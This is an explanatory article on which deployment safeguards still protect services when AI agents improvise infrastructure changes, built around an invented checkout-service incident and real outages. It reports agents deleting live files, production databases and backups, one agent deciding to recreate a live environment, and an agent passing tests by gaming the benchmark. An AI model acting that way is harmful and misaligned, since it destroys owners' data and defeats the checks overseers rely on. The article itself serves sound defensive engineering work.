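# Which software-deployment safeguards work when AI agents improvise infrastructure changes

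## How planned software releases are kept safe, and what an agent does differently

Deployment safeguards are the checks and limits that keep a faulty change from reaching a running computer service, or that contain and reverse the damage when one gets through. Companies need them because changes are the most common cause of service failures. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its workbook for the engineers who keep its services running, traces most incidents to someone releasing a new program version or configuration.

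Engineers developed these safeguards for changes that people write down, discuss and schedule, but AI agents now make changes too. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as commands and cloud interfaces, and choosing each step from the results of the last. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, which rent out computing over the internet, all offer agents for operating infrastructure, meaning the servers, databases, networks, storage and permissions on which software runs. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark paper, also lists general coding agents that engineers have used on clusters of live machines. Such an agent can work out a change in the middle of the night and make it only once, on something that has no copies. Whether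 a safeguard still helps depends on what it needs in order to work.

### An ordinary release

Google uses the term "release engineering" for everything that gets code from a repository, where a team stores it, into production, the live system customers use. Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, described her company's version of the process in a 2020 article, *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, which AWS (2021) attached to its comments to NIST, the US standards agency.

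A change starts with code review. A colleague must read and approve it before it joins the main copy of the code. A program called a pipeline then carries it to production and blocks any change that nobody reviewed. No engineer needs to look at the change again, so the reviewer has to judge more than whether the code is correct. Under the article's sample checklist, the reviewer also checks, before deployment, whether existing monitoring covers the change and whether the team can easily roll it back, which means returning the system to its state before the change. AWS sends configuration, operating-system patches and infrastructure through the same kind of pipeline.

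Automated tests come next. Unit tests check small pieces of the program, using simulated versions of whatever those pieces depend on. Integration tests then call the real interfaces in pre-production environments, which are copies of the service without customers. The team makes the last of these copies as much like production as it can, including the alarms. Google's engineers still expect some defects to get through, because a test environment never matches production exactly and the tests probably don't cover every situation.

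Hence the canary: a small part of the service, or of its traffic, that gets the change first, while engineers or software compare it with the unchanged rest, which Google calls the control. If a new version fails 20 per cent of requests and receives 5 per cent of the traffic, customers see an overall error rate of 1 per cent. AWS puts the new version on a single machine, which typically serves at most a tenth of the requests in its area. (How much traffic a canary needs before the comparison means anything is a question of its own.)

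If the canary does well, the change moves on to the fleet, the set of near-identical machines or service copies that receive it. AWS uses a staged rollout, which applies the change to larger and larger parts of the fleet with a check between stages. The rollout starts in a region (one of the provider's geographic groupings of data centres) that gets few requests. It then moves to a busy region, where customers are likely to use all the new code, then to three regions at once, then up to twelve, then the rest. Within a region, the pipeline typically replaces no more than a third of the machines at a time. Each new machine must pass a health check, an automatic test of whether the service still works, before the pipeline replaces another.

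Some faults take hours to appear, so the pipeline also waits. The typical minimum wait is one hour after each single-machine stage, twelve hours after the first regional stage and two to four hours after each later one. A change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

During a release, the deployment system monitors alarms for errors, slow responses and overloaded machines. If one goes off, the system starts restoring the previous version, often before the on-call engineer has begun working on the problem. This is quick because the old version still exists as an unaltered package. AWS's customer guidance *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* warns against modifying running systems in place, because a team whose change fails has to modify them again to undo it.

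AWS teams also bar releases from starting at night, at weekends and on holidays, when it takes longer to reach an engineer if the automatic rollback isn't enough. An urgent fix can move faster, but only by shortening the waits, and the company's most senior engineers must examine it first.

### What the process takes for granted

Liguori does not list them, but four assumptions lie behind these steps.

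1. The team knows the change in advance. Tests run on a finished package, and there is nothing to test until somebody has finished it.
2. Someone reviews the change as a whole. The reviewer sees every line together and can notice that two harmless edits are harmful in combination.
3. The team makes the same change many times. A canary is informative because the hundredth machine will receive exactly what the first one did.
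4. The team prepares a way back before it starts. Automatic rollback needs an earlier state to return to, and a signal, chosen beforehand, that sets it off.

Planning and repetition can fail separately. Engineers can write out a change to a company's main database, review it and rehearse it on a copy, but they still have only one main database to change. It is a single target, meaning that it exists only once, so no part of it can receive the change first. DNS records, which translate a service's name into a network address, and permissions policies are usually single targets too. Someone can also improvise a change and apply it to two hundred identical machines, so that the change is repeated but not planned.

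### How an agent changes infrastructure

An agent that operates infrastructure works in a loop. It has a goal, calls a tool, and uses the result to choose the next call. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure agent gives the example of an alarm about high memory use. The agent queries the service's measurements and finds that memory use has risen for two hours to 94 per cent. It checks for recent releases, finds none, and retrieves the record of an earlier incident that a restart resolved. It proposes a restart, an engineer approves it, and a final check shows memory use at 42 per cent. Microsoft contrasts this with a script, which runs the same action whatever the context. An agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service on one occasion and adding capacity on another.

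An agent may repeat the loop several times. *AI in SRE*, a Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on site reliability engineering (keeping large services running), describes an agent called AI Operator that waits for a set period after each remedy. If the incident is still going on, it investigates again and works out a new remedy. Nobody can write the later remedy in advance, since it depends on how the earlier one turned out. This dependence shaped the design of *SREGym* (2026), a live test environment for such agents, because the outcome of a multi-step repair is observable only while the system runs.

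A change that an agent improvises may not be known in advance. Li and colleagues describe the planned alternative, infrastructure as code, in which an engineer writes down the state the infrastructure should have, and a tool such as Terraform compares that with the known state and builds a plan of operations. An agent can use these tools, but it can also call the cloud provider's interface directly, one operation at a time, and then the first sign of a mistake may be an error message from the provider. Even an agent with a clear plan may not know the effect of its next step, because others are working on the same infrastructure. Li and colleagues imagine one agent assigned to destroy a virtual machine while another is assigned to destroy and recreate it. Depending on timing, either the replacement is destroyed as well or the unwanted machine comes back, and neither agent gets a message that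 explains why.

Review also works less well for an agent's changes, though this is less obvious because a person may still approve every action. Under the Review setting in Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a person accepts or rejects each action as the agent proposes it, while under the Autonomous setting the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. Approving actions one by one is a real check, but the approver can't see the later steps because they don't exist yet. The approver also has to know the system's current state. Engineers at Google Cloud keep a person in the loop for now because a command that is safe in one state may be unsafe in another. Their example is rollback, which is generally but not always safe.

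Many agent actions are one-offs on single targets. Others are routine, such as a restart, which is the same operation whether a person or an agent orders it. But the steps an agent takes before it acts can vary from run to run, even when the task is the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats this variation as a separate dimension of reliability and measures how closely an agent's sequences of actions match when it repeats a task. According to the paper, varying sequences make audits harder and change how an agent can fail. Across the 15 models and two benchmarks it covers, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. An agent's past success is therefore weaker evidence that it will succeed again than a script's would be.

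The remaining safeguard is a way to reverse the change. An agent may devise a reversal after the fact, and the highest level of autonomy in the Google paper includes doing so, but if nobody has prepared one, reversal may turn out to be impossible. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported such a case in September 2026. A developer had asked the coding agent Claude Code to rebuild a copy of a project. The existing script couldn't refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own clean-up script, which deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, along with the version history that might have been used to restore them. The account rests on one since-deleted Reddit post, and the files were the developer's own work, for which he admitted he had kept no proper backup. The case is still a clear example of an improvised change, meaning one that an agent composes while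 running, that nobody reviews as a whole, and that the agent may never make again.

People improvise too, so some of the gaps are older than AI agents. An engineer who gets a call at 3:47 also tries one thing and then another, and AWS lets its developers override the pipeline's blocks when a release is needed to recover from a serious fault. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect an agent's error to have a potentially far larger blast radius (the most damage one action can do if it goes wrong) than a human operator's, and the damage to spread far faster. A person who types commands one at a time has some chance of noticing that the last one made things worse.

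### Two cases that look similar

An agent that only writes code hands its work to the ordinary release process, so by the time the pipeline starts, the change is as fixed and readable as one a person wrote. All four assumptions hold and the safeguards still apply, but the volume of changes strains them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that line-by-line review cannot keep up with four to ten times as much code and ends in rubber-stamping. Rollback also gets harder, because when dozens of changes go out in quick succession, returning to the last good version may remove a security patch released in between.

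Tests also matter more when agents write the code, and agents can pass them in unwelcome ways. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. Its version ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values when needed instead of storing them. They conclude that evaluation before deployment is only a proxy for acceptable behaviour afterwards, which is a reason to keep canaries and monitoring for agent-written code.

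The usual safeguards largely fit when a company releases a new version of the agent itself. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes releases that can include prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as code. A company can freeze and review all of these, then try the new version on part of the work before wider use. This protects the company against a bad version but does not cover each action a good version takes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that restores the old configuration when a new one fails its trial, but notes that this does not reverse irreversible side effects outside the agent. For example, it would not bring back a record that the new version had deleted from a customer database.

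### A checkout service at night

An invented incident will serve for the rest. The checkout service of an online shop is failing at night, and the company's agent has the instruction to fix it. Forty identical servers run the service. Each of them holds 20 connections to the database, a connection being an open line over which a server sends its queries, and the database accepts 1,000. No engineer has planned what comes next. The agent settles on three actions:

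- (A) raise the limit from 20 to 50 connections on every server;
- (B) point the service's single DNS record at another load balancer, a device that spreads incoming requests over servers;
- (C) delete a storage volume, a disk that exists separately from any server, which it has classed as unused.

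## Sorting an agent's changes by which safeguards can apply

A company could meet all three of the checkout agent's proposals with one rule, such as an engineer's approval for everything. That would leave some protection unused, because the proposals differ in which safeguards can act on them. The job therefore starts with three questions about each action:

- Does the target have copies? If it does, a canary and a staged rollout are possible.
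- Can anyone undo the action, and until when? If so, rollback is available up to that moment.
- Will harm show within minutes? If it will, a health check can detect it and set off a rollback.

A change that allows one safeguard may not allow another. An agent clearing old log files from two hundred servers can try the command on a few servers first, but nobody can restore the deleted files.

| Action | Does the target have copies? | Can anyone undo it, and until when? | Will harm show within minutes? | Usual release safeguards that remain |
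| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: raise the connection limit on forty servers | Yes for the servers, no for the database they share | Yes, at any time, by setting the limit back to 20 | Probably, if the service is busy | Canary, staged rollout, health check, rollback |
| B: point the DNS record at another load balancer | No | Yes, as long as the old load balancer still runs, but with a delay | Usually | Health check, rollback |
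| C: delete the storage volume | No | Only if a backup exists or the provider delays the destruction | Not necessarily | None |

The question about copies applies to everything a change touches, including things the command doesn't name. Action A changes forty servers, but it also adds load to a database it doesn't mention. With 50 connections each, the servers could try to open 2,000, and the database accepts 1,000. The time of day also matters, because the servers may not need the extra connections at night, and the problem may not appear until customers arrive in the morning.

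With B, the agent can restore the old address in seconds, but DNS resolvers store each answer for a set time. If that time is an hour, some customers will keep going to the wrong load balancer for up to an hour after the correction.

C is the hardest case. The agent has classed the volume as unused, perhaps because no server is attached to it, but a job that runs at the end of each month might attach it, read it and detach it again. The harm would then appear weeks later. A backup kept for seven days would not help, because it would expire before then. The company therefore has to prevent the mistake beforehand or arrange a long enough delay between the agent's command and the destruction of the data.

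A backup also has to survive the action it is meant to reverse. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, retells the account of Jeremy Crane, who founded PocketOS, a platform for car-rental companies. In April 2026 a coding agent was working for him in a staging environment, a copy meant for tests, when it ran into a mismatch in its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and the company lost its production database together with the backups. In a Swedish case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a television show. A backup system existed but had failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. (The broadcaster attributes the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI.)

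In the PocketOS case, the agent was wrong about what its command would affect. An agent that makes this kind of mistake will also answer the three questions wrongly. The answers should come from the cloud provider's records or from an engineer who knows the system, and someone should check any claim by the agent that a volume is unused.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Actions like C seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from customers' use of Claude models through the company's API. Claude rated each call from its context and judged 0.8 per cent of them to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, for instance restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have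 a person involved in some way.

These numbers are a loose guide for someone who runs infrastructure. Nearly half of the calls were software engineering, and agents that make long series of file edits contribute far more calls than agents that do one thing and stop. The share of irreversible actions among commands to a cloud provider could be much higher. Claude also couldn't distinguish live work from tests. Anthropic's researchers checked by hand and found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so they treat the human involvement figures as an upper bound. A person was apparently present in 67 per cent of the calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest.

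The rate is per call, and a repair may take a hundred calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly and at random, a task of that length would have about a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one. The true figure is probably lower because the calls are surely not spread evenly, but Anthropic could not measure it because it had no reliable way to link calls into tasks.

Rating calls one at a time can also miss irreversible combinations. Suppose an agent deletes a backup and then, an hour later, deletes the original. The first deletion looks harmless because the original still exists, and the second looks recoverable to anyone who believes the backup still exists, but together they can't be undone. So someone has to consider the agent's earlier actions when judging whether each new one can be undone.

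If about one call in 125 is irreversible, a company can hold each of those for careful review, which would hardly be practical for every call. This works only if something other than the agent's own judgement marks the irreversible calls in advance.

### Rules for one-off changes made by people

Companies dealt with unrepeatable changes long before they had agents. Many of them follow ITIL, a published set of practices for managing IT services. According to AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, ITIL's fourth version defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, even indirectly, so A, B and C all qualify. A fifth version is out, but according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, the guides to individual practices haven't changed yet, and updates due in the second half of 2026 would add material on AI to some of them.

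ITIL sorts changes into three types. ServiceNow's *Change types* defines a standard change as one that people make often, with repeatable steps and a proven history of success. The organisation approves the procedure in advance, so nobody approves each instance. Metro State University's *Change Enablement* describes a normal change as one that people must schedule, assess and authorise, with more assessment where the risk is higher. An emergency change cannot wait.

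*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) explains that such rules exist for one-off work because many outages come from mistakes like typos or tests accidentally run against live systems. Stanford University IT's *Change Types* requires a task to pass through the normal process three to five times without problems before it can become standard. The task must then repeat "with no deviation", though staff may fill in blanks such as a server name or a port number. Stanford reserves emergency changes for restoring a service or preventing an imminent failure, and staff record, review and approve them afterwards.

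An agent can make standard changes, such as restarting a server through a fixed procedure, where it improvises only the decision to restart. But a change that the agent has just composed has no history, so it cannot be standard, and the normal route is too slow when a checkout service is failing at night. That leaves the emergency route. A and B would qualify for it, but C would not, because deleting an unused disk does nothing to restore the checkout service and can wait until morning. The old distinction between emergency and normal changes would therefore remove the most dangerous of the three actions from the night's work without any new technology.

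However, approving an emergency change afterward is useful only if someone can still reverse it. ITIL's change types depend on how familiar and urgent a change is, so a company that relies on them for an agent also has to check whether each change can be undone.

Another common rule about change tickets, the records a change normally requires, fits agents badly. AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud* offers a rule of thumb that a resource which is "auto-deployed without human triggering" needs no ticket. Its example is a group of servers that grows automatically when traffic rises. The exemption makes sense there because the group can only add servers from an image (a stored template) under change control, so people have already accepted every server it adds. Read literally, the rule would also exempt whatever an agent creates on its own, even though no such template limits what the agent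 does next.

Google went further and stopped most people from changing its live systems by hand. Its zero touch production policy requires every change to be made by automation, checked by software beforehand, or made through an emergency route that leaves a record for auditors. The slides for the 2019 talk give an example of the mistakes the policy was meant to prevent. An engineer tries to shut down a cluster that has no customer traffic but shuts down a live one instead, because of a mistyped name, a wrong command in the clipboard or the wrong terminal window.

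In one tool Google describes, an engineer sends a command to a program called the Tool Proxy instead of running it on the server. The proxy checks a written policy to see whether this person may use this tool. It waits for a second person's approval if the command is sensitive, then runs and logs the command. The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies. A proxy can also spread restarts out over time, so that a mistaken one does less damage. Google estimates that the policy could have prevented or mitigated about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated. It also lists drawbacks, including that the policy file can contain errors and that a broken proxy can lock engineers out.

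The scheme is somewhat ambiguous about agents, but the sensible reading puts them on the engineers' side of the proxy. Google elsewhere describes the purpose as automation that makes "predictable and controlled changes", and an improvised change is neither. An agent is software, but on this reading it doesn't count as the "automation" that can change production directly. Google already reports the same benefits from its proxies whether the client is a person or a program.

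### A limit inside the tool

Checked tools and written procedures are not enough if the tool accepts any number. On 28 February 2017, the team that runs S3, Amazon's storage service, was investigating a slow billing system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an authorised engineer following an established playbook ran a command to remove a few servers but entered one input incorrectly. The command removed many more servers than intended, including ones that supported two other parts of S3. One tracked where every stored object in the region was, and the other allocated space for new objects.

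Both parts needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously since then, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. Service returned to normal a little over four hours after the command. AWS could not update its public status page for the first two hours because the page's control panel depended on S3.

This action looked easy on the three questions because the servers had copies, the harm was obvious at once, and the team could restore the capacity. But restoring it took hours, so it's worth asking how long a reversal takes as well as whether one exists. The change also resembled what Stanford would call standard, a known procedure with a value to fill in, and the mistake was in that value.

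AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a part of the system below its minimum capacity. Limits like these work the same whether an engineer or an agent supplies the number. The checkout company could put one on action A by having its configuration tool reject any setting that lets the forty servers open more connections than the database accepts. But somebody has to think of the quantity in advance, and B and C contain no quantity to limit. For an action on a single target, the nearest equivalent is to block the action entirely, for example with a tool that will not delete volumes.

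### Whether agents are a new case

If these rules already cover one-off changes, a company might only need to apply them to agents. A dispute at Amazon is about this point.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes a February 2026 Financial Times report, based on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, about an interruption at AWS the previous December. According to the report, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. The agent decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

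Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It described the event as very limited, affecting only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. It said no customer had contacted the company about it.

Amazon accepts that the interruption happened and that an AI tool was involved, though it called the tool's involvement a coincidence. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The 13-hour figure and the account of the agent's decision to delete and recreate come from the unnamed sources. Amazon calls the event brief, and its published reply doesn't mention the decision. Employees, also unnamed, described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said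 that this outage had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false".

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated the AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The newspaper also reported that in both incidents the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon has not explicitly confirmed this, but it has said that it added mandatory peer review for production access after December, which suggests that a second person didn't have to agree before then.

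The evidence favours the view that AWS had a suitable rule and did not apply it in this incident. For the established safeguards to have failed against the agent, a reviewer would have had to look at Kiro's proposal and approve it, or the agent would have had to find a way round the review. Nobody has reported either. A request to delete a live environment is short and alarming, so a second engineer would have had a good chance of stopping it.

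That partly supports Amazon's view of the cause. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, though we don't know how likely that was. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures, so outsiders cannot check. If the employees are right, the rule did not apply because the agent inherited an engineer's permissions by running on the engineer's behalf, which let it delete live systems without review and without anyone having to decide that it could.

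In March 2026 Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about a run of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the briefing note, which listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. Fortune (2026) reports that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Because a person made the change, the case is weak evidence about agents that act on their own.

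The older rules seem sound for one-off changes, but each has an exception that an agent can easily use. It can borrow an engineer's permissions, count as automation, or claim an emergency and get approval afterwards. The rules allow these exceptions on the assumption that changes come from either a person who answers for each step or a script that does the same thing every time, and an agent is neither. A company that lets an agent work on its checkout service has to close the exceptions explicitly. Until an action has a good enough record to count as a standard change, the company should treat the agent's proposal like one from a newly hired engineer.

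## When a canary works on an agent's change and when it cannot

Of the checkout agent's three proposals, only Action A, raising the connection limit, goes to many copies of the same thing, so it is the obvious one to try a canary on. The canary would probably pass, but the change could still bring the shop down.

### What a canary measures

Google describes a canary as effectively an A/B test, which depends on the changed and unchanged groups running under the same conditions. If the shop's card-payment provider slows down during the test, both groups slow down, and the difference between them stays about the same. Without the unchanged group, engineers could not tell whether the provider or their own change caused the slowdown.

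The comparison needs:

- copies, some of which stay unchanged as the control;
- representative traffic, meaning that the canary gets the same mix of requests as the other servers, at a busy enough time;
- enough events, such as failed requests, to separate a fault from chance;
- a fast signal, so that harm appears while the canary is still small;
- little interaction between the groups, so that a fault in one does not also affect the other.

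Google's engineers say that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary at three in the morning can pass a change that fails at noon. Adding artificial requests when traffic is low would be dangerous on a checkout service. The engineers warn that artificial load on a billing system can lead to real charges on customers' cards.

Google's engineers suggest that a canary use perhaps a dozen measurements at most, and they prefer failed requests and response times to processor use, which can rise without harming anyone. Operators may ignore or switch off a canary that keeps raising false alarms. The measurement window also has to fit the canary's length, because if a thirty-minute canary counts errors over the past hour, errors from before it started can count against it.

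They also strongly advise running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. If an agent raises the connection limit on some servers and repoints the DNS record five minutes later, it won't know which change caused the effects that follow.

### How many requests are enough

Suppose the checkout service gets 1,000 requests a second during the day, spread evenly over its forty servers. Each server then gets 25 a second, or 15,000 in ten minutes. If 0.1 per cent of requests normally fail, an unchanged server will show about 15 errors in that time. If the change raises the rate to 1 per cent, the changed server will show about 150. A count like this usually stays within about two square roots of its average, so a healthy server would usually show between 7 and 23 errors, and 150 is far outside that range.

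Smaller faults take longer to detect. If the change raises the error rate only to 0.15 per cent, the canary should have 22 or 23 errors after ten minutes, which a healthy server might also have. After an hour, the expected count is 135 for the canary and 90 for a healthy server, and chance typically moves the healthy server's count by only 9 or 10.

At night the same canary is much weaker. When the whole service receives 20 requests a second, the changed server handles 300 in ten minutes. It would be expected to return 0.3 errors if the change is harmless and 3 if the change has raised the error rate to 1 per cent. A faulty server would return no more than one error about one time in five, while a healthy server would return at least one about one time in four. Collecting 15,000 requests would take more than eight hours. Putting the change on ten servers would clearly distinguish the two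 cases in ten minutes, with about 30 errors against 3, but it would also expose a quarter of the customers to the change.

The checkout service is already failing, though, which makes the test easier in one way. If half the requests fail on the unchanged servers, about 150 of 300 requests to the changed server should fail if the change does nothing, and hardly any if it works. An agent could see that difference within a minute or two. But the usual rule stops a rollout only when the canary does much worse than the control, so a useless change would pass. During an incident, the canary should have to do clearly better than the control. Even then, a side effect that makes an extra 0.5% of requests fail will be hard to see until the main fault is gone.

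Some changes have no control group. A job that runs once a night on one machine produces one result a night, and engineers can only compare it with the previous night's, which came from different data. The shop has only one database, so they can only compare its response times before and after a change. Google's engineers consider such before-and-after comparisons risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement. A team that releases on a Monday, for example, may compare a working day with a weekend.

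A before-and-after comparison still detects gross faults. It may detect them sooner than a small canary, because all the traffic reaches the change at once, but the fault also affects every customer. A canary works better for a nightly job that divides its work among many machines, because some of those machines can run the new version. Google's engineers say that each piece of work should stay within one group of machines from start to finish, and that the canary has to last at least as long as one piece takes.

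### Action A and the database behind it

With its current limit of 20 connections, each of the forty servers can hold its share of 800 connections to the database, which accepts 1,000. Each server that the agent changes can open 30 more. Assume that every server opens as many as its limit allows:

| Servers changed | Connections the servers try to open | Room left under the database's limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
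| 0 | 800 | 200 |
| 1 | 830 | 170 |
| 4 | 920 | 80 |
| 6 | 980 | 20 |
| 7 | 1,010 | None: 10 too many |
| 13 | 1,190 | None: 190 too many |
| 40 | 2,000 | None: 1,000 too many |

The first changed server passes the canary. It responds at least as well as the others, and the database has room for 170 more connections. Extra traffic or a longer wait would not reveal the fault, because it doesn't exist yet with only one changed server.

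At the seventh server, the database starts refusing connections. It refuses whichever server tries to connect last, which may be an unchanged server that has just restarted and needs its 20 connections back. The unchanged group then looks worse than the changed one, and a program that only compares the two groups would approve the next stage. Google's engineers warn that two groups that share a data store can affect each other or get worse together, and they advise checking absolute measures as well. Here, that means the database's count of open connections. An alarm set at 900 would go off at the fourth server, before the database had refused any connections.

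The size of the stages also matters. AWS's usual steps go from one machine to a third of them, which here would mean going from one server to thirteen and from 830 connections to 1,190. The damage would reach all forty servers because they depend on the same database, so staging the rollout would not limit the harm to the changed servers. At night, when the servers open few connections, even the last stage may pass.

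The canary would also have missed this fault in a planned change. If an engineer had written the change a week earlier and a colleague had approved it, the first server would still have brought the total to 830 and passed. Planning would have helped by giving someone time to multiply 40 by 50. The limit already suggested for the configuration tool would do that calculation for the agent, and it protects a known shared limit better than a canary does. A canary is more useful for faults that nobody thought to check for.

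### Agents that run their own canaries

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, says that an agent should itself stage its change, run a canary, validate the result and only then widen the rollout. It argues that a change can be unsafe while it is under way even if it is correct once complete.

The advice is sensible but has had little testing on agents. Of the 185 works in the survey's evidence base, 28 evaluate a language model on operations work. Thirteen of those are working systems, and five of them can propose or carry out limited changes. None was evaluated on the full chain from proposal through independent checking and execution to rollback. The case for staging comes mostly from older engineering practice, as the survey says its more stable claims do.

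The advice works for action A if the rollout also monitors the database and every server gets exactly the same change. Planned releases meet the second condition automatically, but agents vary their steps between runs. If an agent composes a new command for each server, running the first command doesn't test the second. It is safer to have the agent write the change once and pass it to an ordinary rollout tool, which applies the same change to every server.

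The first edit to B, the DNS record, reaches everyone whose computer looks up the address, so there is no larger group to expand to. However, Google's engineers list DNS records that hand out several addresses in turn as one way to split traffic, so the agent could temporarily list the new load balancer's address beside the old one. About half of the customers would then try the new load balancer, which is a very large canary, and removing the address would be subject to the same delay as other DNS corrections. The edit itself would still have no canary, so if the agent mistyped the new address, about half of the customers would be sent to the wrong place.

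C, deleting the storage volume, fails the test completely. The agent can't learn anything useful by deleting a small part of the volume first. Having several unused volumes would not help much. They may look alike in the provider's records, but each holds different data, so deleting one safely is little evidence that the next is safe to delete. The agent also gets no fast signal, since the job that needs the data may not run for weeks.

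Some changes to many copies are also unsafe when only some of the copies have been changed. Bilal and colleagues point out that updating a network in the wrong order can drop traffic or create loops, in which devices keep passing the same traffic among themselves, even when the final configuration is correct. In such a case, the canary causes a fault that the complete change would not. Before using a canary, the agent would need to know that the old and new settings can work side by side.

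Another difficulty is who decides whether the canary has passed. If the agent picks the measurements after making the change, it may pick ones that support its own diagnosis. Bilal and colleagues want the decision made by a check that the model cannot bypass. A company can do this by having the team that owns the service choose the measurements and thresholds in advance, even when nobody knows what the change will be. Failed checkouts, response times and open database connections will be the right measurements for most changes to this service.

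The company can then test the check. Bilal and colleagues give an invented example of 40 trial rollouts in a sandbox, 20 with a deliberate fault in the canary and 20 healthy. The system rolls back 18 of the faulty rollouts and 2 of the healthy ones, so it catches 90 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of healthy changes. The overall rollback rate of 50 per cent would not show either figure. They also ask for uncertainty ranges. With only 20 faulty trials, catching 18 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 70 to 97 per cent.

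### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Even companies that use canaries every day skip them for some changes. Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025 much of that traffic failed, in what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019.

Engineers were gradually changing permissions on a database cluster. Every five minutes, a query on that cluster produced a file for Cloudflare's bot detection. The file listed the traits, called features, that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request comes from a person or a program. Whoever wrote the query had assumed it would only have access to one database, so where the new permissions were in place, it also returned rows from a second. The file normally contained about 60 features. The bad version had more than the 200 that the software on Cloudflare's machines would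 accept, so the software crashed when it read the file.

The permission change went out gradually, but the file that depended on it went to every machine in the network at once. A canary on the database would not have caught the problem, because the database was working as intended and the harm was in another system. The partial rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. The query sometimes ran on a changed part of the cluster and sometimes on an unchanged part, so the network kept failing and recovering, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Even during the outage, the engineers briefly tested an older version of the file and saw it restore service before sending it everywhere.

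A canary that counted errors would have missed part of the damage. Some of Cloudflare's machines ran an older version of the software, which gave every request a bot score of zero instead of returning errors. Customers who had set their sites to block bots would therefore have turned away many real visitors. A canary could have caught this only if someone had thought to monitor the scores.

The company had a second outage less than three weeks later that more closely resembles an agent's work. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually raising the maximum size of requests that its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool, so they switched it off through a system that applies settings to all servers within seconds. They followed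 a well-defined procedure, but nobody had used it on this type of rule before, and it triggered a fault that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of the company's web traffic.

The first of the two December changes had a plan and a staged rollout. The second was a reaction to what the first had revealed, and it skipped staging because it looked minor. An agent's work consists mostly of changes like the second. The tool that applies the settings therefore has to enforce staged rollout, so that small follow-up changes are staged too. A rule that covered only planned tasks would miss them.

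Cloudflare drew a similar conclusion in *Code Orange*, a plan it published in December 2025. New software already went first to employees, then to growing shares of customers starting with those on free plans, and the system could reverse a release automatically. Configuration changes had no such stages because the company needed to react quickly to attackers, and they could reach 90 per cent of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare now considers that speed useful but rarely necessary. Under the plan, configuration changes go through the same stages as software, and each team must define in advance what counts as failure and how to respond.

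By May 2026 Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a tool that packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. Cloudflare's software also now keeps the last good configuration when it can't read a new one. The company believes this work would have prevented both outages. That is easy to accept for the crashes, because the fault appeared as soon as a machine loaded the file, and Cloudflare has many near-identical machines and heavy traffic. It is less certain for quiet faults like the zero scores. Cloudflare also says only that "in most cases" internal changes no longer take effect everywhere at once.

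### Splitting a target so that it has copies

Under the same programme, Cloudflare also created new groups to test on. It now runs its Workers runtime, which executes customers' programs on the company's network, as several independent services for different groups of customers. One handles only free customers and gets each change first. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases this way in one week. If a release breaks something, the company expects it to affect a small percentage of free customers before the system reverses it. Free customers may use the service differently from paying ones, so the first group may not be fully representative, but Cloudflare evidently prefers to take the risk with them.

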